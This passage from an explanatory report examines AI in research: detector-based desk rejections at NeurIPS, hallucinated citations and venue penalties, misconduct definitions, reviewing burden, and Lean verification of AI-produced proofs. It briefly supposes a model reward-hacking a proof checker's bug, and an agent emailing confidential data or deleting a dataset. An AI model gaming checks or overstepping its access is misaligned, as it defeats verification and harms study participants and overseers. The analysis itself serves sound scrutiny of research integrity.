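| Window size | Submissions scoring 50% or more | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% | ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more |
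|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | – | – | – | 0 of 10 |

The chairs chose windows of about 100 words. With a cutoff of 90%, this setting would have missed three of the ten papers that ChatGPT wrote, but it reduced the share of submissions above the cutoff from 42.7% to 12.7%. The chairs were clearly willing to miss a good deal of AI writing to accuse fewer people wrongly.

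They also tested different kinds of editing by having GPT-5.5 alter one passage of about 100 words from each of ten papers published in 2022. The changes ranged from correcting punctuation to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted edits but did flag the clearly forbidden uses. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model wrote 20% or less.

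The chairs set these thresholds:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author submitted several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | Request for evidence | 123 |

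They desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, normally with no appeal. The authors of another 123, or 12.7%, had until 15 June to provide evidence or face rejection too. (It is a coincidence that 12.7% of submissions also scored 90% or more, since those who could send evidence scored below that.)

The evidence was a provenance record, meaning saved material that shows how the authors produced the paper. Authors had to link to an online copy with its version history and mark three versions: before any AI editing, just after the heaviest AI editing, and as submitted. They then had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence if authors argued well for it. They do not appear to have published how many of the 123 submissions avoided rejection.

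### How many honest authors might it catch?

Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, criticises how people talk about the detector, though she was writing about a disputed fiction prize, not NeurIPS. A single "accuracy" figure combines false positives, where the detector labels human writing as AI, with false negatives, where it misses AI writing. A program that labelled everything human would have no false positives but would be useless. Bender objects that Pangram's case studies report one kind of error at a time. One found that Pangram caught 998 of 1,000 texts from a Google model, and another found no false positives in 25,996 student essays. She takes a perfect score as a sign that the test may be flawed, for example because the essays were already in the detector's training data.

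The NeurIPS chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean wrongly flagging about one paper in 969. In their own, much smaller check, they ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on the social effects of computing held before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or more.

That result is compatible with an error rate above zero. If the true false positive rate is *r*, the chance that 159 human-written papers all pass is (1 − *r*)^159. It falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.9%, so with 95% confidence the rate is no higher than that. If people had written all 969 submissions, a detector with a 1.9% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 18 of them. The true number might well be zero, but 159 papers are too few to tell.

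The editing test is consistent with a much higher error rate because it used only ten passages. If Pangram flags a share *r* of passages with a given kind of permitted editing, the chairs' chance of seeing no flags was (1 − *r*)^10, which is still 5% when *r* is about 26%.

Neither number is the error rate of the final decisions. The FAccT check used large windows and a 50% cutoff, while most of the rejected papers had to score at least 80% on smaller windows, which should lower the error rate. But NeurIPS authors in 2026 could legitimately use ChatGPT to tidy a draft, which no FAccT author could have done in 2022, and that might raise the rate.

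The 26% is the rate of wrong flags for single passages, but the chairs rejected whole papers. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 windows of 100 words, and a score of 90% requires flags on at least 54 of them. If each window had an independent 26% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of reaching that score would be practically zero. But the windows aren't independent, because the same person wrote them all and probably edited them with the same tool. If Pangram wrongly flags one page, it is likely to wrongly flag the next. The test can't show where between zero and 26% the rate of wrong flags for whole papers lies.

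A false positive rate also differs from the share of rejections that are wrong. If 18 of the 178 rejected papers had complied, about one rejection in ten would be a mistake, even with a false positive rate under 2%. Measuring that share would require finding out how a sample of rejected authors had actually worked. The appeals could have supplied some of that information, but only about papers whose authors could appeal.

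Two of the further conditions could work against people whose writing Pangram misreads. If an author's natural style resembles a chatbot's, all her papers will tend to score high. The rule on authors with several papers counts the second high score as more evidence against her, though it may be the same mistake repeated. The rule on declarations is a sensible way to catch people who lie, but an author who truthfully declares that she used no AI can lose her paper at a score of 50%, while one who admits to copy-editing with AI is safe up to 80% unless another condition applies. The author who used no AI also cannot appeal, even if she has years of drafts to show.

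### Who should have to prove it?

The chairs argue that the burden of proof belongs on authors. They accept that careful users of AI often can't be distinguished from rule-breakers, but think the research community shouldn't have to separate them. AI prose can be slick and still depart from what its authors meant, and a reviewer who has to work out what they meant is doing the authors' job. Authors are also the only people who have the drafts, and saving them takes almost no effort.

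This is a good argument for future conferences, and the chairs expect such records to become the default. It was less fair to people who submitted in 2026, because the policy required a statement and an attestation but included no instruction to keep a version history. Someone who wrote on her own laptop and saved over each draft could have followed every rule and still had little to send.

ICML was more cautious in a similar case that year, when it enforced a ban on AI use against reviewers who had agreed to it. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) says that the conference used no general AI-text detector and that a person verified every flagged review. The conference still rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had violated the ban.

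A more basic objection is that a detector examines only prose, so it can't show who had the ideas. One author might take her whole argument from a chatbot, write it up in her own words, and get a low score. Another might spend a year on an argument, have a model write it out from her notes, and check every sentence, yet her paper could score 100%. The track's rule was about who wrote the text, so rejecting the second paper enforces it correctly. But the chairs defend the rule partly by arguing that reviewers can't otherwise know whether people supplied and verified the ideas. A low score is at best weak evidence that they did, in that anyone who writes out an argument themselves has to go through it.

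Version histories have the same limitation. They record when text entered a file, and a whole section pasted in at once is worth asking about. But if an author reads a chatbot's argument in another window and types it in slowly, the history will look entirely human. Saved prompts, which BJPS and the Royal Society can already ask for, would show more if she handed over all of them. An honest author has better evidence, since dated drafts and notes can show her argument developing over several months, and a detector's score can't outweigh that. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an ordinary disclosure can also help, because the author made it before anyone accused her.

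## Who answers when AI-assisted research is wrong?

Anyone can identify a hallucinated reference by searching for the cited work and finding that it doesn't exist, whereas people can disagree about what drafts and detector scores show about how a paper was produced. Venues have therefore tested their rules on responsibility mostly on reference lists. Nearly all venues hold the people who sign a paper responsible for its contents, however they produced them, but the same mistake has led to very different outcomes.

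### A hundred references at NeurIPS

In January 2026 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI text, published a list of 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports a scan of 4,841 papers that found the citations in 53 of them, though it also gives that number as 51. At least three reviewers had read each paper. According to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, the software searched the web and academic databases for every reference, and an employee checked each one it flagged.

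GPTZero profits from findings like this, and ICLR had already hired it to screen submissions. But the company published the whole list, so readers can check it, and some of the errors are obvious. One entry cites "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credits an article on avatars to John Smith and Jane Doe. Other entries garble real references, such as one that combines the title of one paper with the authors, year and conference of another.

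Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by type in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, judging 66 to be complete inventions and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. Four more have a real link or identifier that leads to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicks on it sees a real article and may look no further. One of the invented citations has a plausible title about how language models work internally, a topic in alignment research, and lists the author as "N. Nanda", which resembles the name of a real researcher in the field.

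Ansari traces another invented reference to the first version of an earlier preprint, and suggests that a language model learned the error from its training data. GPTZero's list suggests instead that the NeurIPS paper's authors carried the reference over from their own preprint. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an early version of the same paper.

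The NeurIPS board told Fortune that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the content of those papers was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, authors might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it for a formatted reference. The conference's 2025 policy allowed it to revoke papers over unchecked references, but the board announced no penalty.

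Jessica, a contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog, argues in *Machine learning research is not serious research* that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, since authors cite earlier work to support their claims. She thinks this applies however many references are fake, and even if the main result survives. In her view, authors who let a model handle their citations and don't check them either don't know that models invent references, which is hard to believe of machine-learning researchers, or don't prioritize accuracy.

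She accepts that it can happen by accident. A friend of hers, rushing to meet a deadline, gave a model a correct list of references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that didn't exist and listed the friend as one of its authors.

The board was defending the results, while Jessica was criticising the authors' conduct, and both have a point. A proof doesn't become wrong because a reference to background reading is fake. But readers who can't repeat the experiments rely on the authors' care, and a fake reference is evidence that the authors were careless. The strength of that evidence depends on the reference. A paper by Smith and Doe suggests that nobody read the list, while a wrong coauthor on a real paper is very weak evidence of carelessness. Jessica's definition allows for this by counting a reference as hallucinated only if an ordinary reader couldn't work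 out fairly quickly which paper the authors meant. Some of GPTZero's 100 probably wouldn't count as hallucinated under that definition.

The Next Web reports on an audit in *The Lancet* that also found this problem in biomedicine. Of the 2.5 million papers audited, about one in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. The NeurIPS rate was roughly one in 91, though GPTZero used different methods and also counted garbled references.

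### Rejections at ACL and ICLR

The Association for Computational Linguistics, or ACL, was much harsher. Before publishing the proceedings of its 2026 conference, its programme chairs ran software over the final versions of accepted papers, and senior organisers checked each suspicious reference by hand. More than 100 papers cited literature that didn't exist, and the chairs desk-rejected them all, although they knew some authors might already have made travel plans. The chairs regarded a non-existent reference as an ethics violation whoever or whatever had produced it, so they did not have to decide whether a model was to blame.

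The chairs later added that, after a meeting with the association's executive, the affected papers "must go through the normal resubmission process". This softens the penalty at most, because the papers aren't reinstated. Authors can apparently resubmit them like any other paper ACL has turned down, which means a delay and another round of reviews.

Timing partly explains why the two conferences responded differently. ACL found its errors before publication, while NeurIPS would have had to withdraw papers that people had already presented. That is a practical reason for leniency, but it means authors who made the same mistake could keep or lose a paper depending on when somebody checked.

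ICLR acted even earlier, while reviewing submissions for its 2026 conference. It promised to desk-reject papers with hallucinated references or extensive, undisclosed use of a language model. It used AI detectors only to choose which papers to examine more closely. The volunteers who supervise the reviewers then had to find concrete evidence, such as an invented reference or a false claim, before the conference acted. Reviewers who posted reviews full of false claims risked having their own submissions rejected. Even so, GPTZero found 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review at ICLR, and Ansari notes that reviewers had rated some of these papers 8 out of 10.

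Authors who committed ethics violations at NeurIPS in 2026 could lose their paper, and the conference might also give their names to other conferences and inform their universities or employers.

### A year without arXiv

arXiv can't reject a paper from a conference, but it can stop someone from posting. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a standard penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. He told Nature that arXiv had long penalised other breaches of its code of conduct, but until recently had no standard sanction for careless use of AI.

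The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the model produced. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a table with a note from the model that the data are illustrative and the author should fill in the real numbers. Polished AI prose doesn't count as evidence, so someone who has a model write a whole paper and then checks it properly would not be penalized.

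CERN Courier (2026) explains that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and that readers can report those it misses. A moderator then documents the evidence, and a section chair must confirm it before arXiv bans anyone for a year. heise online adds that authors get no warning for a first offence, though they may appeal.

Accounts differ on what happens after the one-year ban. Dietterich wrote that later submissions must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, and he gave no end date. Ars Technica (2026) called this requirement permanent, while 4gravitons (2026), a physics blog, described a kind of probation for the next few papers. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. He said that, depending on the reason for the ban, some must then submit peer-reviewed work, and that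 arXiv "typically" lifts the restriction after three such papers.

arXiv's general rules don't settle the matter. They allow it to restrict some authors to work that conventional journals have published, and they set no period for this. Sigurðsson's account is the most detailed and comes from the person best placed to know, so "permanent" is probably wrong. But his wording describes a usual practice, and a banned author could not hold arXiv to three papers.

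Dietterich defends the penalty by asking what else authors have failed to check if they miss something so simple. This is a reasonable concern about a paper with a table of placeholder data. It is weaker for one bad reference in a list of eighty, since the authors may have run every experiment carefully and left the bibliography until the last night. The economist Jim Miller made a similar point in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, comparing the offence to one that deserves a speeding ticket. Other academics called him a fraud for it.

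Enforcing the ban may be a bigger problem than its severity. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Reese Richardson of Northwestern University cites an estimate of nearly 150,000 hallucinated references on four preprint servers in 2025. If thousands of arXiv papers a year contain them, staff will have to either judge every case and hear the appeals, or punish a few authors and leave the rest with little reason to worry. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin still welcomes the ban, mainly as a measure against paper mills, companies that produce papers and sell authorship.

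### Error, negligence and misconduct

An author whom arXiv has banned has not necessarily committed research misconduct, which in the United States has a narrow definition. The current rule of the Office of Research Integrity, which covers research that the US Public Health Service supports, has bound institutions since January 2026. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism:

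- fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them;
- falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research;
- plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit.

The researcher must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and have departed significantly from accepted practice in the field. The rule excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Acting recklessly means acting with indifference to a *known* risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Ordinary negligence, where a researcher should have noticed a risk but didn't, is therefore not misconduct, even if it ruins the paper.

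A hallucinated reference often doesn't meet the definition, because a bibliography entry is neither data nor a result. It comes closer if the paper reports a finding from the invented source, for example that Lee and Kim measured an error rate of 4%. The authors have then reported a made-up result, although a model invented it.

The authors' state of mind is harder to judge. Suppose a historian of medicine uses a chatbot for the first time and cites sources it invented, not knowing it could do that. She is careless, because she should have looked up what she cited, but she isn't disregarding a known risk. A machine-learning researcher who does the same can hardly plead ignorance. He is arguably reckless if he knows that models invent sources and submits the reference list unread because he doesn't care, but he is negligent if he meant to check it and forgot.

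An unchecked table of results is much worse. If a model fills in illustrative numbers and the authors report them as measurements, the paper contains fabricated data. The authors would struggle to call this an honest error if they knew the model might do it and never compared the table with their own experiments. They could reasonably call it one if they had made the comparison and missed one altered figure among hundreds.

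arXiv doesn't need any of this to impose a ban. It asks whether the authors checked, which is close to a test of negligence, and it can often answer from the paper alone. A university that investigates misconduct has to establish what a particular person knew. This makes arXiv's standard far easier to apply, but it also means that a ban tells a future employer less than a finding of misconduct would.

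### A coauthor who never saw the AI-written part

Suppose the statistician on a medical paper checks the analysis, and a colleague then adds a model-written introduction containing three invented references. She agrees to the submission without reading the new pages. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv typically holds all coauthors jointly responsible if everyone listed has consented to the paper. Because she consented, she and her colleague could both be barred from posting there for a year.

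Under the federal definition she would almost certainly be innocent, because investigators have to consider her own state of mind, and she didn't know that anyone had used a model. ICMJE would expect her to help find out what went wrong, but it would also point out that an author must approve the final version, and she approved it without reading it.

Some shared liability is fair here, because the reference list is the part of a paper that any coauthor can check without special training. The case for sharing liability would be weaker if the model had written image-processing code that she wasn't qualified to read. Venues could make every author bear a rejection or retraction, but ban only those who produced the faulty part or had agreed to check it. Authors would then have to record who checked what, and a senior researcher might be tempted to assign the checking, and so the blame, to a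 student.

ICML has gone furthest in the other direction. In 2026 it rejected 497 papers because an author had broken its AI rules while reviewing other people's work, so coauthors lost a paper over something unrelated to it. AISTATS, a smaller conference, lowered its decision on such papers by one level, according to an email quoted in a comment on Jessica's post. Fifteen papers went from poster to rejection, but a paper with a more prestigious "spotlight" would have become a poster, so the penalty for the same offence is lighter when reviewers liked the paper more.

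arXiv makes an exception for someone whose name a colleague added without asking. Sigurðsson calls adding a name this way major misconduct in its own right and says arXiv would generally refer it to the institutions involved.

### An error that a competent reader would miss

None of the reference cases involves an error that was hard to find. Even when a citation's link works but leads to the wrong paper, anyone who compares the two titles will see the mistake. Errors in analysis can be harder to find. A model might write a program that silently drops patients whose records contain an unusual date format. If the totals look plausible and the code passes sensible tests, two careful statisticians could read it and approve it.

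The authors are still accountable. They have to answer the person who finds the error, correct the paper, and withdraw it if the conclusion no longer holds. But they don't deserve blame, just as they wouldn't if a human programmer had made the same slip. The phrase "full responsibility" blurs this distinction because it covers both the duty to put things right and the deserved penalty. arXiv does respect the distinction in practice, since it penalizes authors only when there is incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check, which would spare those who checked and missed something.

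What counts as careful also changes with what people know. If a journal reports next year that a popular model often drops records in this way, authors who skip the relevant test afterwards will have a much weaker excuse.

### A company's name on the byline

arXiv would not suspend thousands of physicists because one of them posted a bad paper in the collaboration's name. Sigurðsson says it would rely on the collaboration to identify whoever had posted without clearance and to impose the main sanction, though arXiv might suspend that person as well. It has had several such cases, including some in which complete outsiders put a collaboration's name on a paper without telling it.

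This works for a collaboration like ATLAS, but less well for a paper signed only "OpenAI", such as the one on Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. If that proof had been wrong, the company could have corrected it, but a venue that wanted to sanction someone would have had to trust the company to name the right person. The federal misconduct rule wouldn't have helped, because it covers allegations against individuals and usually doesn't apply to research a company funds itself.

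Naming a corresponding author, as Fortnow asked, would solve most of this problem, because one person would then stake their professional reputation on releasing the paper.

### When an agent ran the experiment

An AI research agent makes many small decisions that nobody reviews, such as which data to exclude or when to stop an experiment. If one of them ruins the study, it may seem that nobody is to blame, a problem called the responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour in use, so neither its maker nor its operator has that control.

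Robert Sparrow illustrated the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) with an imagined autonomous weapon that decides to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could choose unexpected targets, the commanding officer did not order the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong because war requires that someone be answerable for such deaths.

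The obvious reply for research is that a person chooses to publish. Unlike a bomb, which does its harm when the machine acts, a false result stays on a computer until somebody releases it. The researcher doesn't need to have predicted the agent's decisions, because she can examine what it did. If she can't tell whether the result is sound, she can keep it to herself or say that nobody has checked it. She has complete control over whether she presents it as established.

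This reply closes the gap for most papers. Sometimes nobody may deserve blame, as with the dropped patient records, but that is less of a problem in science than in Sparrow's war. A wrong paper mainly needs someone with a duty to correct it, and the researcher who signs it takes on that duty whether or not she was at fault.

Holding whoever decides to publish a paper responsible for it does not cover harm that an AI agent causes before publication. An agent might email confidential data to the participants in a study, or delete the only copy of a dataset, and withholding the paper would not undo either. Responsibility for that harm has to rest on the decision to give the agent that access. The rule also doesn't help if the agent can post papers by itself, because no person decides to release any particular one. Whoever set it up that way has in effect approved its papers in advance, which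 is reckless with a system known to invent results.

### What falls on the developer

The venues' rules place none of this responsibility on the company that made the model, unless the company publishes the paper itself. That is mostly right, because the company doesn't know what a researcher will use a chatbot's answer for, and a researcher who could blame the company would have less reason to check the answer.

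But some errors are much easier for a developer to prevent than for thousands of users to catch. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI search tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Tay found, as earlier studies had, that such tools almost never invent a source. A company that sells a research assistant without such a check has chosen to leave the checking to its customers, and it should at least tell them so. It should also publish its known error rates and warn users when it finds a fault in a particular version, much as the maker of a laboratory instrument would. If it hides a known fault, it shares the blame for the faulty papers that result, though their authors still have to correct them.

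Even with better tools, authors would still have to check their citations. Tay found that the remaining errors include real papers cited for claims they don't support. Code can confirm that a paper exists, but someone has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

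## What does it cost to check research that a model has written?

A language model writes a claim and its citation in seconds, but reading the cited paper to see whether it supports the claim can take hours. Models have also reduced the effort of writing a whole paper far more than the effort of checking one, so more of the work now falls on reviewers and readers, who are mostly unpaid.

The effort of writing also used to discourage weak submissions. Suppose a paper takes its authors 300 hours and its reviewers 24. Few authors would spend 300 hours on a paper with a one-in-twenty chance of acceptance. If a model cuts the authors' share to 10 hours, the same paper may be worth submitting. Each acceptance then takes twenty submissions on average, which is 200 hours of work for authors and 480 for reviewers.

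### A conference that doubled

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, according to its organisers' *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with those rules, the public list of submissions had 1,665 papers on it in November 2026.

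If each paper gets three reviews and each review takes eight hours, reviewing 800 papers takes 19,200 hours and reviewing 1,665 takes 39,960. If the 99 members of STOC's programme committee reviewed all 1,665 papers themselves, each would work about 404 hours, or ten full-time weeks, in the thirteen weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. Committee members can pass papers to outside reviewers, but the total number of hours stays the same.

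Eight hours per review is a guess, and checking a difficult proof can take days. The total reviewing time doubles whatever the true figure is, unless reviewers read less carefully. If they had only the 19,200 hours that 800 papers would need, they would have less than four hours for each review.

STOC's organisers report that submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and that ICLR went from 20,000 submissions for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. On the same assumptions, reviewing the 60,000 ICLR submissions would take 1.44 million hours, or about 800 people working full time for a year. ICLR was already growing quickly, so AI can't explain all of its increase. STOC's jump is harder to explain without AI because submissions there had been flat for two years.

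Reviewers can't reject all the extra papers, because some of them are good. The organisers complain that people can now make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field, or why anyone cares. Such authors may give a conference talk and be unable to answer basic questions about it.

### Making authors pay some of the cost

STOC limits each author to five submissions, which still lets one person ask for 120 hours of other people's time. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, allows 25 papers per author, but for 2027 it added a rule that each person may submit at most one paper on which no author has the publication record to qualify as a reviewer. This seems better than a simple cap because it ties the number of papers a group can submit to its ability to review other people's.

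STOC submissions are also public and carry their authors' names. The organisers hope that people will be less willing to post a half-finished draft that everyone can see. Because the papers are public, reviewers can also put them into a language model without breaching confidentiality.

The most unusual rule, in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but an author must give the talk and be visible in it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

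Videos take reviewers little time. If all three reviewers of every paper watched a 25-minute talk, it would add about 2,080 hours, or 5% of the total. Authors have more work to do, because someone who doesn't understand a proof has to learn it well enough to explain it. But reviewers can't interrupt a video, so an author could memorise a script that a model wrote. Reviewers would probably learn more from ten minutes of live questions, though arranging 1,665 interviews would take a lot of work. The rule could also hurt people who understand their work but speak badly. STOC ignores production quality, but a correct paper can still be rejected because of a muddled explanation.

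### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians can hand part of the checking to a computer. In formal verification, a program checks every step of a proof, which spares people much of the repeated manual checking that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. The most prominent system is Lean, which dates from 2013. A full check goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language. The definitions usually come from Mathlib, a large library that experts have checked.
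2. A person or a model writes the proof as code.
3. Lean compiles the code into elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules, and rejects the proof if one doesn't.
4. Someone lists the axioms that the proof relies on, in case it assumes something it should have proved.
5. Someone compares the theorem in the code with a trusted copy of the statement, and runs the proof through other checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

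The last step matters more when a model wrote the code. Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness (its ability to reject false proofs). A model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit such a bug. That would be reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Lean cannot check whether the statement in the code matches the one claimed in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose the code states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

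Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof and readers may then believe the stronger claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had said only that some Lean code went with the paper, but a hurried reader could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

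Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is sensible because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

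### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. At ten seconds a line, reading the code once would take one person about 26 years of full-time work.

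Checking the proof by machine took hours. By late that evening Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files and run several checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of them checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain and use the system, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

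Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model found the proof. Claude was running ordinary programs, and other people reproduced their output independently, so the connection is less worrying than it would be if the checks had relied on Claude's opinion.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this version too, and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six checkers accepted it after five hours. Sernau also posted a "readable edition" about four times as long, so shortening a proof evidently doesn't make it easier to follow.

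All this was possible because the statement took almost no work. Mathlib already included a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The length of the proof mattered mainly for the hardware, but hardware can be an obstacle too. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking a very large proof is therefore easier for someone who has access to a university cluster or whom the company chooses to help.

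### When the statement is the hard part

In October, OpenAI announced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and OpenAI's model produced one. A Millennium Prize also requires a proof of the "mass gap", which was still open. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine the work before its release.

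The committee accepted the mathematics, but it had to do more than check the proof by computer. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A computer check of the proof could not have revealed this. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

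The two cases required very different amounts of work. Checking the Riemann proof took about a day and mostly used computers. In the other case, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics on 3 November, a week after OpenAI's announcement, and few people in the world could do that work. There was also an informal proof to read, which is 1,147 pages long according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

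Many mathematicians objected that the committee was keeping the material to itself. The committee replied that a short hold allows experts to publish a result together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. The weak first theorem supports this argument, because readers could have taken it for the full result. But dozens of people checked the Riemann proof at once because anyone could download it. On 25 November the committee gave way and released everything it had, marking each item as unassessed. It said it would not delay releases again until physicists had discussed the policy openly.

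A sensible compromise would be to release formal code immediately and delay only the announcement of what it proves. Readers could then start checking the proof by computer while experts examined the statement it proves.

### Novelty, credit and understanding

No proof checker would have caught the missing credit in the Yang–Mills work. Lean tests whether a conclusion follows, so a proof that takes its central idea from a 1985 paper without citing it will pass. People have to trace where the ideas came from, although a model can help them search. As a first step, Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof now lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

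Novelty is easy to judge for a famous open problem, because everyone would have heard of an earlier solution. It is much harder to judge for most of the 722 papers that OpenAI released. Someone has to know the literature on each topic, where the same result may appear under different terminology. Establishing that a minor lemma is new may take longer than checking that it is true.

Understanding the research takes the most effort. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct.

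The objection about certainty was answered within a day. Few referees have ever examined a long proof as thoroughly as those checkers did. The claim about responsibility is also too strong, because Alpöge released the proof under his own name and the Lean and Mathlib communities publicly vouched for it. The association had a point about understanding. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the proof's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but doesn't fully prove any of them and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

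How much this matters depends on what a reader wants. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they became unconditional whether or not anybody could follow the argument. But a mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem has to understand it, and most of the work of understanding it had yet to be done.

The same thing happened with Alpöge's result on the six-dimensional sphere. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement, and Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes that this proof was making mathematicians confident the result was true. But they had only begun to understand Alpöge's argument and how it related to the formal one. A formal proof of a theorem doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right, because the paper may use a different argument.

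Ordinary checking has a poor record on the same problem. An influential 1996 paper claimed that the structure Alpöge found could not exist, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Its claim may have discouraged people from looking for the structure for almost thirty years. A formal check would have been very useful, had one been practical.

### Experiments have no proof checker

Experimental researchers have nothing like Lean. Rerunning a paper's analysis can confirm that the code produces the published numbers, but not that anyone collected the data, that the comparison was fair, or that the code measured the right thing. A program that silently drops some patients' records will give the same wrong answer every time. Somebody has to repeat the work or examine it closely to find such problems.

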